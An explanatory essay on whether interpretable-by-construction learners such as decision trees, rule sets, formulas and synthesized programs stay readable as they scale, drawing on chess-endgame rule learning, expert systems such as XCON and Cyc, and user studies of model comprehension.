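# Does transparency survive scaling in learners that are interpretable by construction?

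## What does "interpretable by construction" mean?

In machine learning, an algorithm derives a model from data, so no programmer writes it by hand. In most current systems the model is a neural network, which is a long list of numbers called weights or parameters. A person cannot tell from these numbers why the network gives one answer and not another. Other methods produce a decision tree, a set of logical rules, a formula, a computer program or a layer of named concepts. These methods are interpretable by construction, because people can read the model itself without an explanation added afterwards.

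The usual alternative is post-hoc explanation, which means training an opaque model and then fitting a simpler account to its behaviour. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* that such accounts are approximations and may not match how the model reached its decision, whereas a readable model describes its own logic exactly. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise defines intrinsic interpretability by an explanation that is "inseparable from the computation itself".

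An exact description, such as a tree with a million branches, can still be useless to a reader. Researchers disagree about how far readable methods can grow before this becomes a problem. Chaudhuri, in *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*, writes that interpretability is often at odds with performance. Barbiero (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, calls the trade-off an artefact of model design and reports language models that match opaque equivalents with no loss of interpretability. These claims are hard to weigh against each other without knowing what each author means by "interpretability", and Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) complain in *Foundations of Interpretable Models* that the field has no agreed definition.

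### The learner and the learned artifact

Much of the confusion comes from using "simple" for both the learner, which is the algorithm that turns data into a model, and the learned artifact, which is the resulting model. In *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*, Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025) represent the learner as a function that takes instances X with their labels Y and returns a predictor f: X → Y. They add that opacity is often a property of the type of predictor, not of the algorithm that found it.

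A very short learner can produce a very large artifact. Karpathy's *microgpt* is 200 lines of Python that contain everything needed to train a small language model and generate text with it. Trained on 32,000 names, it produces a model with 4,192 parameters. GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, had 1.6 billion, roughly 380,000 times as many, and Karpathy puts modern models at hundreds of billions. Karpathy describes everything that separates the script from production systems as "just efficiency." A fuller training program by Karpathy, which the developer Willison describes, has about 8,000 lines and produces a model with about 561 million parameters, or some 70,000 per line.

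Someone can also understand a learner that outputs symbols completely and know almost nothing about a particular artifact it produces. For example, the standard way to grow a decision tree is to find the test that best separates the classes, divide the data by it, and repeat on each part. That is nearly the whole algorithm, and nothing in it limits the size of the tree.

### One task in five forms

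Suppose a lender has records of past loans. Each record gives the borrower's late payments over two years, debt as a share of income, length of credit history, and whether the borrower repaid. The lender wants a model to decide whether to lend to new applicants. The table shows what five kinds of learner might output, with invented numbers.

| Form | Learned artifact |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | Three or more late payments? If yes, refuse. If no: is debt above 40% of income? If no, approve. If yes: is the credit history at least five years long? If yes, approve; if no, refuse. |
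| Rule set | Refuse if there are three or more late payments. Refuse if debt is above 40% of income and the history is shorter than five years. Otherwise approve. |
| Formula | Score = 2 − late payments − 4 × (debt ÷ income) + 0.3 × years of history. Approve if the score is above 0. |
| Program | Set a counter to 0. For each of the last 24 months, add 1 if the payment was smaller than the amount due. Apply the rule set, with the counter as the number of late payments. |
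| Concept bottleneck | A neural network turns scanned bank statements into three numbers between 0 and 1, labelled "pays late", "heavily indebted" and "long history". Refuse if "pays late" is above 0.5, or if "heavily indebted" is above 0.5 and "long history" is below it. Otherwise approve. |

After three tests, the tree approves an applicant with one late payment, debts of half a year's income and a six-year history. The formula also approves this applicant, with a score of 2 − 1 − 2 + 1.8 = 0.8. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, converts such a score s into a probability by 1 ÷ (1 + e^−s), here about 69%. The tree and the rule set encode the same decisions, but the formula can decide differently because a strength can offset a weakness in a sum. For example, an applicant with three late payments, debts of 20% of income and a ten-year history scores 1.2 and gets the loan,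 which the tree would deny.

Real lenders use models of this kind. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) notes that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains credit models using logistic regression and cites interpretability as a reason.

The program in the table works on raw monthly statements of any length, while the tree needs someone to count the late payments first. Program synthesis is the automatic search for such a program, given examples or a specification to satisfy. The search usually combines the basic operations of a small purpose-built language, discards combinations that logic rules out, and tests the rest.

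A neurosymbolic system joins this sort of symbolic part to a neural network, which often handles perception. A simple case is the concept bottleneck, which splits the prediction into two steps. In the notation of Barbiero and colleagues, these are P(C | X), the probability of the concepts given the raw input, and P(Y | C), the probability of the answer given the concepts. A person can read the step from concepts to answer, but a neural network still performs the step from bank statements to concepts.

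Chaudhuri gives an example from animal research, in which a synthesis method called NEAR learned a one-line program that classifies whether two mice in a video are sniffing each other. The program's accuracy was 0.87, against 0.89 for a neural network. In Chaudhuri's reading, the program classifies the mice as sniffing if they are close together, or if they are further apart but have similar accelerations. This reading is short because it leaves out the program's nine numerical constants, which settle the borderline cases. Even for a one-line program, then, following the general idea is easier than working out the answer by hand.

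### Simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency

Lipton named these different achievements, and most later work has kept his names. He argues that "interpretability" covers several distinct ideas, and that a claim about it means little until its author defines the term.

A whole model has *simulatability* if a person can use the input and parameters to work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. All the loan artifacts in the table meet this standard except the concept bottleneck, whose network is too large.

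*Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, as "debt above 40% of income" does. This rules out even short models if their inputs are anonymous or heavily processed. Lipton also warns that parts with clear names can be misread. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the other inputs include old age, infancy or weak immunity, so a reader who takes the weight for the effect of the vaccine will be wrong in at least one case.

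*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the learner. Training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution, even on new datasets. Lipton found no such guarantee for deep learning. Short code does not ensure this kind of transparency. Anyone with some patience can read the 200 lines of Karpathy's script and still not know what training will find.

Researchers do not always use these terms consistently. Billa and colleagues, who compared sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets, class decision trees and symbolic regression (the search for a formula that fits the data) as simulatable, and linear and additive models as decomposable. They apply "algorithmic transparency" to models whose path from input to output can be inspected, which shifts the term from the learning algorithm to the model it produces. Their trees are simulatable because the experimenters limited the depth to six tests,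 so the label does not apply to decision trees in general.

Lipton similarly notes that a model's size and the computation behind a single prediction can grow at very different rates. A full binary tree three tests deep has 8 leaves, while one twenty tests deep has 1,048,576. Each applicant passes through only twenty tests in the larger tree, so a loan officer could explain any one refusal in a couple of minutes but could not realistically read the whole tree.

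Which quantity matters depends on who is asking. The later magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* mentions a refused applicant who wants to strengthen the next application or contest a mistaken premise. That applicant needs only the path that led to the refusal, while a regulator checking whether any applicant could be refused for a bad reason needs the whole tree. Guidotti and colleagues call the two measures local and global complexity. In a rule model, they count the conditions in the rule that applies for local complexity and the total number of rules for global complexity.

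The distinction also applies to neural networks. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a language model, has 2.8 trillion parameters but activates only 104 billion of them at a time, under 4%. Both are far too many for anyone to work through by hand.

Lipton concludes that "neither linear models, rule-based systems, nor decision trees are intrinsically interpretable". People may disagree about what counts as a reasonable time to work through a model by hand, but human cognition is limited enough that plausible answers span only a few orders of magnitude, and a deep tree or an unwieldy rule list can take longer than any of them allows. Such a model may be less simulatable than a compact neural network. For example, a network with three inputs, two hidden units and one output has eleven parameters, and a patient person with a calculator can run it in a minute or so. A deep tree may well be more decomposable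 than this network, though, since each of its tests still has a plain meaning and the two hidden units may have none.

### What grows when a learner scales

"Scaling" can refer to the task, the data or the model. These tend to grow together, so it is easy to blame the wrong one when an artifact stops being readable.

The task becomes harder if the lender moves from household loans to business loans. More facts matter, there are more exceptions, and even a perfect rule might be long. Changing the learner would not shorten that rule, although a better vocabulary may.

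Adding more data is a different kind of change. With ten million household loans on file instead of a thousand, the question is the same and the best rule may be too. But the records support finer distinctions, and a learner with no limit on size will add branches to capture them. A penalty on size prevents this, with some loss of performance. Billa and colleagues found that the formulas from symbolic regression stayed small on large datasets because the method penalises complexity, but that its performance fell relative to competing methods on those datasets.

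Model size is partly a design decision, because a designer can allow more rules, more parameters or a bigger library of functions while the task and the data stay fixed. If an experimenter limits a tree's depth and then trains it on more and more data, the tree will stay small because of that limit. The informative result is how much accuracy the tree loses because of it.

### Three ways to lose transparency

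The most obvious way is through size. FICO's *Combining Machine Learning with Credit Risk Scorecards* describes credit models that average the scores of thousands of trees, with tens of thousands of parameters that have no simple interpretation. Each tree is readable, but the company writes that with such a model, one cannot tell a borrower, a regulator or even a risk analyst why someone got a particular score. FICO has an interest in saying this because it sells the scorecards it recommends instead, but it also concedes that the large model predicted better. Finding out how much of such a model a person can take in requires experiments on readers.

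Symbols can also lose their meaning in a model that stays small. *Interpretability in ML*, an overview on the Alignment Forum, describes a decision tree only three tests deep, trained to recognise handwritten digits from 784 pixel values. The tree was right half the time, much better than a tree of the same size built on features such as the number of corners, but the author could not see why it split on those particular pixels.

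A wrong name is worse than a pixel number because it misleads readers, and nothing in the text shows that it is wrong. If the network in the loan example has learned to output "long history" for older applicants, whatever their credit record, the final rule still reads the same. Barbiero and colleagues treat this as a problem of translation. They define a concept as a link between a symbol and a set of objects, and they call a translation sound if it keeps the objects the same. The Latin "rubrum" is a sound translation of "red", but "unum", which means "one", is not, and a reader who sees only the words cannot tell the difference.

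The remaining way is through behaviour, when a reader cannot work out what an artifact will do even though it is short and all its names are accurate. For example, one rule repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). Anyone can carry out a step, but two starting values that differ only in the tenth decimal place typically lead to quite different numbers within about forty steps, and a reader cannot tell which numbers by looking at the formula. A lending program of a few lines could be similarly hard to predict if it adjusts its own threshold each month in response to the previous month's defaults.

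Barbiero and colleagues count a model as fully interpretable to a user if the user, reasoning in familiar terms, would reach the model's answer on every possible input. Checking every input is rarely possible, since even a hundred black-or-white pixels allow 2^100 of them, about 1.3 × 10^30. If ten yes-or-no concepts carry all the information that matters, the number of cases falls to 1,024. But this reduction holds only if the concepts match their names, so making a model more predictable in this way can make the reader more dependent on those names.

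Formal verification uses software to prove that a program has some property on all inputs, without listing the cases. According to Chaudhuri, it tends to be efficient only for programs that are small or that allow separate proofs for separate parts. It can sometimes handle a neural component without analyzing it, by replacing the network with an arbitrary choice and proving the program safe for every possible choice. A lender could prove this way that nobody with three late payments on file ever gets a loan, provided that a symbolic rule checks the file before the network's output has any effect. The proof would not cover how the network treats other applicants.

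## What happened when early rule learners and expert systems grew?

Researchers first ran into these problems in the late 1970s, when they began teaching computers to judge chess endgames. An endgame with three or four pieces has few enough legal positions for a computer to list them all with their outcomes. A researcher can therefore check a learned rule on every position, and a chess master can judge whether the rule makes sense.

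### A correct tree that a chess master could not read

In 1978 the computer scientist Ross Quinlan was visiting Stanford University, where the machine-intelligence researcher Donald Michie had set a class a hard programming exercise. Quinlan solved it with the learner that became ID3. ID3 grows a decision tree from a small set of examples, looks for other examples the tree gets wrong, adds some of them to the set and grows a new tree from scratch. It repeats this until it finds no more mistakes.

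The exercise used the chess endgame of king and rook against king and knight. Quinlan then tried a harder version, in which the program had to recognise positions where the side with the rook can force checkmate or the capture of the knight by its second move. Chess masters could take half a minute to judge such a position, and were occasionally wrong. Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, reports that ID3 took 34 seconds to build a tree of 177 nodes (tests and final answers) from 715 examples, each described by 49 attributes. The tree ran five times as fast as the best program Quinlan could write by hand, which had taken him months to write.

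When a chess master looked at the tree, the result was "a total blackout". Michie does not say how many experts tried or for how long, so this is an anecdote. He adds that his laboratory saw the same thing with other endgames and industrial colleagues saw it in circuit-board fault finding and process control.

Some learned rules were readable, so learning from examples does not by itself make rules opaque. Michie also describes a study in which a program learned rules for 19 soybean diseases from 307 diagnosed plants, then misdiagnosed one of 376 new plants. The plant pathologist Barry Jacobsen, whose own rules had scored 83%, improved them to 93% and then adopted the program's rules as reference material.

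### The human window

Michie wanted a standard that would distinguish the soybean rules from the chess tree. In Quinlan's summary of it, quoted in Gaines's *Structured and Unstructured Induction with EDAGs*, a learned concept must be correct, a computer must be able to run it, and a person must be able to assimilate and use it. In practice, Michie asked the expert reviewing a rule whether it made sense to them and whether they could check it in their head.

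A program can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Van Emden and Vellino illustrate this in *From Chinese Room to Human Window* with the endgame of king and queen against king and rook. One program contains only the rules of chess and searches through moves and replies until the game ends. A person can understand that program but cannot carry it out, because short-term memory fails after a few layers of moves. The other extreme is a table that lists the best move for every position. Anyone could look up a move in it, but the table gives no reason for the move.

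Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories built such a table, with about four million entries. At a conference in Toronto in 1977, two international masters played the queen's side against it from theoretically won positions and repeatedly failed to win. They wanted to know the ideas behind its defence, but the table contained none.

Programs between these extremes group positions under a common description or divide the game into stages with their own goals. Michie's *human window* is the part of this range where people can both understand a program and carry it out. These two requirements are close to what Lipton later called decomposability and simulatability. Later researchers developed the human window into the cognitive window, a set of proposed bounds on how complex a useful learned theory can be.

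Michie was concerned about safety. Van Emden and Vellino retell one of his examples, from the Dutch steel company Hoogovens, which automated a rolling mill in the 1970s and kept its operators as supervisors. The operators could not understand how the line behaved under computer control. At first they were tempted to intervene when it was running well, and after they learned to hold back, they failed to intervene when they should have.

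### Breaking a problem into readable pieces

Michie's remedy was to divide a large problem into smaller ones before learning anything. His student Alen Shapiro tested this on an endgame in which White, to move, has a king and a pawn one step from promotion against Black's king and rook. White wins 129,825 of the 209,718 legal positions. Shapiro found no treatment of this endgame in the chess books he consulted (*The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, 1983).

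Shapiro called the method structured induction. People choose the sub-problems, and the learner works out the rule for each. Chess experts, including the American master Danny Kopec, helped to divide the problem and supplied example positions. A version of ID3 then learned a tree for each part. Shapiro limited each tree to seven attributes and tried to keep the code for each attribute to one screen. When the code for one attribute grew to 55 lines, he turned it into a sub-problem with five attributes of its own. The new code was longer, at 61 lines, but Shapiro found it easier to understand.

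The finished solution had nine trees. It used 36 different basic attributes and 108 nodes in all, or 122 by the count that Gaines gives for the later book version. The top tree asks five questions in order:

| Question | If yes | Positions decided |
|---|---|---|
| Can White safely capture the rook? | Won | 21,391 |
| Can Black exploit a simple delay to the pawn's promotion? | Not won | 43,663 |
| Does a black piece control the promotion square? | Not won | 36,081 |
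| Is White in stalemate? | Not won | 48 |
| Does Black have a good delayed skewer (an attack that drives the king away and exposes the new queen)? | Not won | 101 |
| None of these | Won | 108,434 |

The second and fifth questions have trees of their own, and some of those lead to further trees. Nearly every test either decides the tree's answer or leads to the next test, so the reader follows a single line of questions. Shapiro concluded that people can process trees of this shape that have no more than about seven tests.

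For comparison, Shapiro gave ID3 the same 36 attributes without dividing the problem into sub-problems. He generated 50 trees this way, and all of them classified every legal position correctly. They averaged 95.6 nodes, fewer than the structured solution, and on average took 15.5% less computation to run. Yet Shapiro judged them much harder to understand. Neither their size nor the attribute names, which were the same, can explain the difference. In a branching tree, what a test means for the outcome depends on the path that led to it, and a reader has to keep many such paths apart. However, this was Shapiro's own judgment, and he did not measure comprehension in a group of readers.

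Node counts also leave out most of the logic, which is in the code that computes the attributes, and a reader who takes an attribute on trust skips that code. The 36 hand-written attributes, such as "White can safely capture the rook", averaged about fifteen statements each in the programming language C, or roughly 540 in total.

Shapiro tried to measure how much the experts' division contributed. The structured solution needed only 61 examples, while a correct unstructured tree needed about 175. Unstructured trees trained on the same 61 examples got 72% of positions right on average, compared with 62% for always answering "won". The initial uncertainty about whether a position was won was 0.959 bits, calculated as −(p log₂ p + q log₂ q), where p and q are the probabilities of the two outcomes. The structured solution removed all of it, and the unstructured trees removed 0.151 bits. Shapiro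 credited the remaining 0.808 bits, or 84%, to the experts' structure. He conceded that this may overstate the structure's contribution, because ID3 may cope better with a few attributes at a time.

The rules' readable form also helped Shapiro correct them. After 364 examples, the rules still misjudged 15 positions. The program could print the reasons for each decision, and Shapiro used these printouts to correct all 15 errors in under two hours.

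But those printed reasons could mislead. The experts had supplied a test for whether White was checkmated, but ID3 dropped it because other tests already gave the right answer. The program therefore classified some checkmates correctly but gave a different reason, such as a delay because the king was on the promotion square. Shapiro thought experts should be able to require certain tests in a rule even when accuracy did not depend on them.

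In Shapiro's other endgame, king and pawn against king, the trees had the same simple shape, but the attributes became "cumbersome and internally opaque". He had a complete table of outcomes from the start, and he often altered an attribute just to fix a single wrong answer. In the pawn-and-rook endgame he had no table until late in the work, so each attribute had to follow the specifications of the experts who would check it.

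Michie's laboratory also applied the method outside chess. WILLARD, a system for forecasting severe thunderstorms, had thirty modules with one learned rule each, arranged on average four levels deep. Its builders used about 140 examples out of a possible nine million situations. Michie writes that its forecasts compared favourably with those of the American national forecasting centre, but he reports no test of how well forecasters understood the rules.

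### Did the readability come from the structure or the vocabulary?

In 1995 Gaines asked whether a learner could have found something like Shapiro's solution without experts first dividing up the problem. He suspected that decision trees were a poor form for this kind of knowledge, so he used rules with exceptions instead. Such a rule gives a default answer unless certain conditions hold, in which case an exception replaces it. The exception can have exceptions of its own. Gaines drew these rules as graphs, in which different paths can share a condition.

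A simple version of Quinlan's rook-and-knight problem shows why this saves space. ID3's tree has twenty leaves, and Quinlan's later program C4.5 derived fifteen rules from that tree. Gaines needed one long sentence: the knight's side is safe unless the black king, the knight and the rook are in line, the rook bears on both the others, and two further conditions hold. The first of those two conditions can be met in two ways and the second in three. With ordinary rules, each combination needs its own rule, so the lost positions alone take six.

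Gaines then ran his learner, Induct, on the pawn-and-rook endgame. The 36 attributes reduce the 209,718 positions to 3,196 distinct descriptions, and Induct received these with no information about sub-problems. It produced a single graph with "White wins" as the default. The main exceptions largely matched those in the experts' version. Induct left out three attributes as unnecessary and added a condition the experts had probably intended, that the delayed skewer be considered only when the white king is not in check. The rarer exceptions to the exceptions, covering 53 cases, matched less well.

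Gaines concluded that the experts' knowledge lay mainly in the attributes, and much less in how they had divided the problem. In the shorter published version, he writes that the expert was absent but "his or her knowledge was still present in the attributes used." Different sub-problems use different attributes, so knowing which attributes an expert is considering is enough to identify the sub-problem. Induct could recover the division because the attributes already implied it.

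This is persuasive up to a point, but the attributes came from dividing the problem into sub-problems. Shapiro wrote that without the earlier structured work he saw little hope of finding an adequate set of attributes. Gaines removed the experts' structure from the learner's input, but that structure had already shaped the attributes.

Good attributes alone did not make the trees readable either. Shapiro's 50 unreadable trees used the same attributes, and Quinlan's tree also relied on attributes that people had selected. Gaines mentions that Stephen Muggleton's program Duce also solved Shapiro's problem correctly, but with 13 sub-problems and 553 rules, at least ten times the size of Gaines's graph. These results suggest that people supplied the meaning of the parts, while the form of the rules determined whether anyone could follow them together. Gaines did not test readers' understanding,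 and he asked for chess experts to examine the rarer exceptions.

Muggleton also tried to get a machine to invent the vocabulary. *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988) reproduces a session with his program CIGOL, which was learning when a chess position is illegal. After two examples in which the kings stood diagonally next to each other, it proposed a new relation, "p39", that held between 4 and 5 and between 5 and 6. Asked to name it, the user typed "adjacent". The definition then covered only those two pairs of numbers, so the name was broader than what the program had learned. When the researchers automated the user's part and accepted every suggestion, the programs usually learned incorrect generalisations.

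For some problems, people may have no vocabulary that a learner could use. Michie and Hayes-Michie sent thirteen chess grandmasters a 71-move winning line with a queen against two bishops, taken from a computed table, and asked them to describe its phases. Three replied, and all three asked that their comments be kept private.

### XCON and Cyc, which people wrote by hand

XCON's history suggests that large rule systems can become hard to maintain even when people write the rules instead of a learning algorithm. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used XCON to configure computer systems. According to Soloway et al. (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, it grew to 6,200 rules over seven years, and about half of them changed every year. It still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming more and more difficult to change.

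The number of rules was part of the problem. An engineer who learned all 6,200 would find about 3,100 of them changed a year later. Some of those changes would have been unavoidable however well the rules were written, because a configuration program has to keep up with the products it configures.

Interactions between rules probably did more damage. In a system of this type, each rule has conditions and an action. The program finds all the rules whose conditions match its current working memory, picks one, and carries out that rule's action, which may change the memory and make other rules applicable. The order of the rules on the page therefore does not determine the order in which they run. To predict the effect of editing one rule, an engineer has to know which others might apply at the same time or soon after. A system with 6,200 rules has about 19 million pairs of rules. Most never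 interact, but an engineer cannot easily tell from a rule's text which ones do.

DEC responded by designing a new rule language, RIME, and writing XCON's successor in it. This suggests the company thought it could fix the poor structure, even if the system still needed many rules. Soloway and colleagues assessed the new version's potential for easier maintenance, which is weaker evidence than a record of years of use.

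Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a far larger project, in 1984 to write down common-sense knowledge in formal logic. According to Yuxi Liu's 2025 obituary of Cyc, the project totaled about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years of work and $200 million, and it failed to reach the general intelligence it aimed for. At ten seconds per assertion and 2,000 hours a year, one person would need about 42 years to read all the assertions.

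Poor structure is a less obvious explanation for Cyc's problems than for XCON's. Cyc's builders divided its knowledge into "microtheories", which are contexts whose assertions have to be consistent with each other but not with those in other contexts. The system could also list the assertions behind a particular answer, so a person could check one conclusion without reading millions of other assertions. Liu's main complaint is that Cyc did not become intelligent, which is a different failure from becoming unreadable. Lenat's company kept most of the knowledge base private, so outsiders had little chance to learn how well its structure worked as it grew.

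## How large a model can people understand?

Shapiro and Gaines judged for themselves whether their rules were readable. Later researchers measured readability by giving people a model, asking questions about it, and recording errors and response times. Most of these experiments test simulatability, which is whether a person can work out what the model will do with a particular input.

### Tables, trees and short rule sets

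Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, showed inexperienced users credit-scoring models as decision tables, trees and rules. A decision table is a grid that lists combinations of conditions with the outcome of each. People answered more accurately, quickly and confidently with tables than with trees or rules, and preferred them. Larger models led to more errors, slower answers and less confidence, although the link with size was weaker in parts of the study. Huysmans and colleagues suggested that beyond some level of complexity a model is no longer useful in practice.

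Piltaver and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible*, timed people as they used decision trees for tasks such as classifying a case or explaining a classification. They too found that complex trees were harder to use.

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) varied several kinds of model complexity separately. They wrote rule sets about the diets and medical treatment of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants worked out a recommendation, checked one, or decided whether a change in the alien's circumstances would affect the answer. The researchers recruited 900 people online but kept only 367, excluding the others mostly for failing the practice questions.

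The rule sets had between two and ten lines, and each extra line added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly. Some sets also introduced up to five new concepts, each standing for a combination of conditions, and each concept added about six seconds. People took about 8 seconds longer for diets and 13 seconds longer for medicines when a concept had its own name and definition than when the rules spelled out the combination each time. Splitting a rule into named parts therefore does not always make it easier to read, at least when readers have just learned the names, rather than already knowing them as Shapiro's chess experts knew "skewer".

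None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people probably dealt with harder rules by taking longer. The practice questions had also screened out many of the people most likely to make mistakes.

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) used harder tasks in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*. They recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of 930. Each participant ran a decision tree, a logistic regression and a very small neural network by hand, on data with two to five inputs. For the regression and the network, a worksheet broke the calculation into single arithmetic steps. Participants then had to predict, without a new worksheet, the model's output if one input changed slightly. A guess had a 50% chance of being right on each question.

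| Model | Original input correct | Changed input correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Slack and colleagues also counted the operations a computer performs to run each model on one input. People took longer as this number rose, but their accuracy clearly fell only for trees. Some participants spent more than half an hour on a neural network, and people consistently failed on the largest networks, so the researchers suggested a limit of around 100 operations. They could not tell whether the number of operations or the type of model caused these failures, because none of their trees or regressions needed as many operations.

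An operation count measures only local complexity. In an example tree from the same paper, each test adds three operations. At that rate, one path through the twenty-test tree described earlier would take about 60 operations, well under the suggested limit.

### Does seeing the model help people catch its mistakes?

One reason to read a model is to notice when it is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model, which adds a fixed amount for each bathroom, each square foot and so on. The model used either two or eight inputs. Some participants saw the amounts it added, and others saw only the final prediction. The two-input and eight-input models made identical predictions for almost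 every apartment, so differences in behaviour came from how the model was displayed.

People who saw the amounts in the two-input model were the best at guessing what it would predict. Those who saw the amounts in the eight-input model were the worst, behind even the people who saw no amounts, so showing all eight apparently made the model harder to predict than hiding them did. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but the result was the same in their first two experiments.

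The model added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it predicted far too high a price for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who could see the per-bathroom amount corrected the price less than people who could not. The result held when the researchers repeated the experiment with prices closer to the American median. For a less unusual apartment, with two bathrooms, the two groups did not differ significantly in how far their estimates were from the model's prediction.

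Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers had distracted people from the apartment. In a third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the amounts corrected its mistakes better than before. In the fourth, some participants saw a note pointing out the unusual apartments, and for them seeing the amounts was almost no disadvantage. Whether people make their own estimate before seeing a model, and what the display draws their attention to, can therefore matter as much as the model's size.

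### Why people sometimes prefer longer rules

People's opinions of a model don't always reflect how well they can use it. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) distinguishes three properties. A model is comprehensible if people can apply it correctly to new cases, justifiable if it agrees with what they already know, and plausible if they accept it as an explanation. For example, the rule that temperatures rise on odd-numbered days and fall on even-numbered ones is easy to apply but conflicts with what people know about the weather.

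To study plausibility, the researchers collected 1,002 judgments from online workers on 158 pairs of learned rules. The rules concerned poisonous mushrooms, quality of life in cities, film ratings and traffic accidents. Each pair had a short rule and a longer one of similar generality. In one pair, the short rule classified a mushroom as edible if it had a certain smell, while the long rule required broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and brown spores.

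People tended to prefer the longer rules for mushrooms and cities, with rank correlations between length and preference of 0.37 and 0.20 on a scale from −1 to 1. Length made no significant difference for films or traffic.

Part of this preference may come from misreading the word "and". In "friends and colleagues", it combines two groups, but in a rule it keeps only the cases that belong to both. When Fürnkranz and colleagues used test questions to make sure another group of participants understood this, the preference disappeared for cities and fell to 0.28 for mushrooms.

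People may also want a fuller description than a learner needs. "Has a trunk" is enough to tell an elephant from other animals, but someone who knows only this rule knows very little about elephants. In a 1993 study by Kononenko, cited by Fürnkranz and colleagues, medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules as too short and preferred explanations that gave a weight for every attribute. In a 2011 study by Allahyari and Lavesson, 100 students rated larger models as easier to understand for data on labour, which the researchers expected them to know something about. For data on contact lenses, which the students probably knew less about, they preferred smaller models.

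These findings concern what people accept or like, so they do not contradict the experiments on errors and response times. Nobody showed that people apply the longer rules more accurately. Preference and performance sometimes agree, as they did for the decision tables. Participants in the alien experiments also rated rules as harder when the rules took longer to use, although Lage and colleagues note that online workers earn more per hour from quick tasks.

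In the first apartment experiment, people reported more confidence in the visible two-input model than in the hidden eight-input one, but followed both equally closely. A developer who only asks reviewers whether a model makes sense could end up with a model that the reviewers find convincing but cannot apply or correct.

### Can a learned program teach people something?

In 1988 Michie proposed a test based on what people can do after reading a model. A *weak* learner makes better predictions as it gets more data. A *strong* learner also expresses what it has learned in symbols. An *ultra-strong* learner teaches this to people, who then perform better than they would after studying the data alone. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) reports what it describes as the first demonstration of an ultra-strong learner.

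Their learner, Metagol, uses inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that cover the positive examples and exclude the negative ones. The researchers invented a chemistry in which the relation Metagol had to learn had the same structure as "grandparent", and Metagol expressed it in four rules. The participants were 43 cognitive science students with experience in logic and the programming language Prolog.

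Half of the students first tried to find the relation themselves, and only one of these 22 succeeded. The other 21 then scored an average of 1.76 out of 7 on questions about new cases. After they saw Metagol's rules, their average rose to 5.24. A separate group who saw the rules from the start averaged 4.33, which was not significantly different from 5.24.

This is a large improvement, but the first score is oddly low. Five of the seven questions had yes-or-no answers, so guessing on those alone would score 2.5 on average. Many students had probably skipped questions or answered "don't know", so part of the gain may come from students attempting more questions.

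An earlier experiment by Muggleton and colleagues suggests that a program's length is a poor guide to how hard it is to understand. They gave 78 students short Prolog programs that defined family relations, some with familiar names such as "father" and others with meaningless labels. The definition of "great-grandparent" took eight rules, or three with a helper relation for "parent". "Ancestor" took only four, but one or two of them were recursive, meaning that they referred back to "ancestor". The students averaged about 6.2 out of 7 on "great-grandparent" and only 4.2 on "ancestor". They always saw "ancestor" last, so tiredness may have lowered the score, but recursion is a likely cause because the reader has to apply the same definition repeatedly and keep track of each step.

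The helper relation cut eight rules to three but did little for comprehension. The only benefit found was marginal (p = 0.09, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the helper had no effect), and it appeared when the names were meaningless and the students had not yet tried to say what the program meant. Students who correctly named a relation also answered more questions about it correctly. For "ancestor", they averaged 5.75, compared with 3.08 for those who named it wrongly. Understanding the name may have helped them answer, but answering may equally have helped some of them find the name.

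### The cognitive window

Learned theories may harm people as well as help them. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, measure a theory's effect as people's accuracy after studying an explanation of the theory, minus their accuracy after studying the examples alone. They propose that this effect depends on a *cognitive window* with two bounds.

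The bound on complexity treats learning as a search through possible theories. Suppose a rule follows one of m templates, with a conclusion and up to j conditions, and each of these uses one of p relations. There are then up to m × p^(1+j) possible rules. If a group of people can take in at most n rules, the bound is

B = m^n × p^((1+j)n).

Ai and colleagues predict that a theory is harmful if it comes from a space of more than B possible theories. Their experiment had four templates, two relations and at most two conditions per rule, so each extra rule multiplies the space by 4 × 2³ = 32. Two rules give 1,024 possible theories, four give about a million, and seven give about 34 billion.

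The bound on workload concerns what people have to keep in mind when they apply the theory. A variable counts as 1, a constant as its number of characters, and a statement as 1 plus the total for its contents. The workload is the sum over everything evaluated along the way. For example, a noughts-and-crosses board with nine squares counts as 10, and working out one legal move counts as 34. A theory, however short, should help people only if applying it takes less work than solving the problem with the smallest sufficient set of basic concepts.

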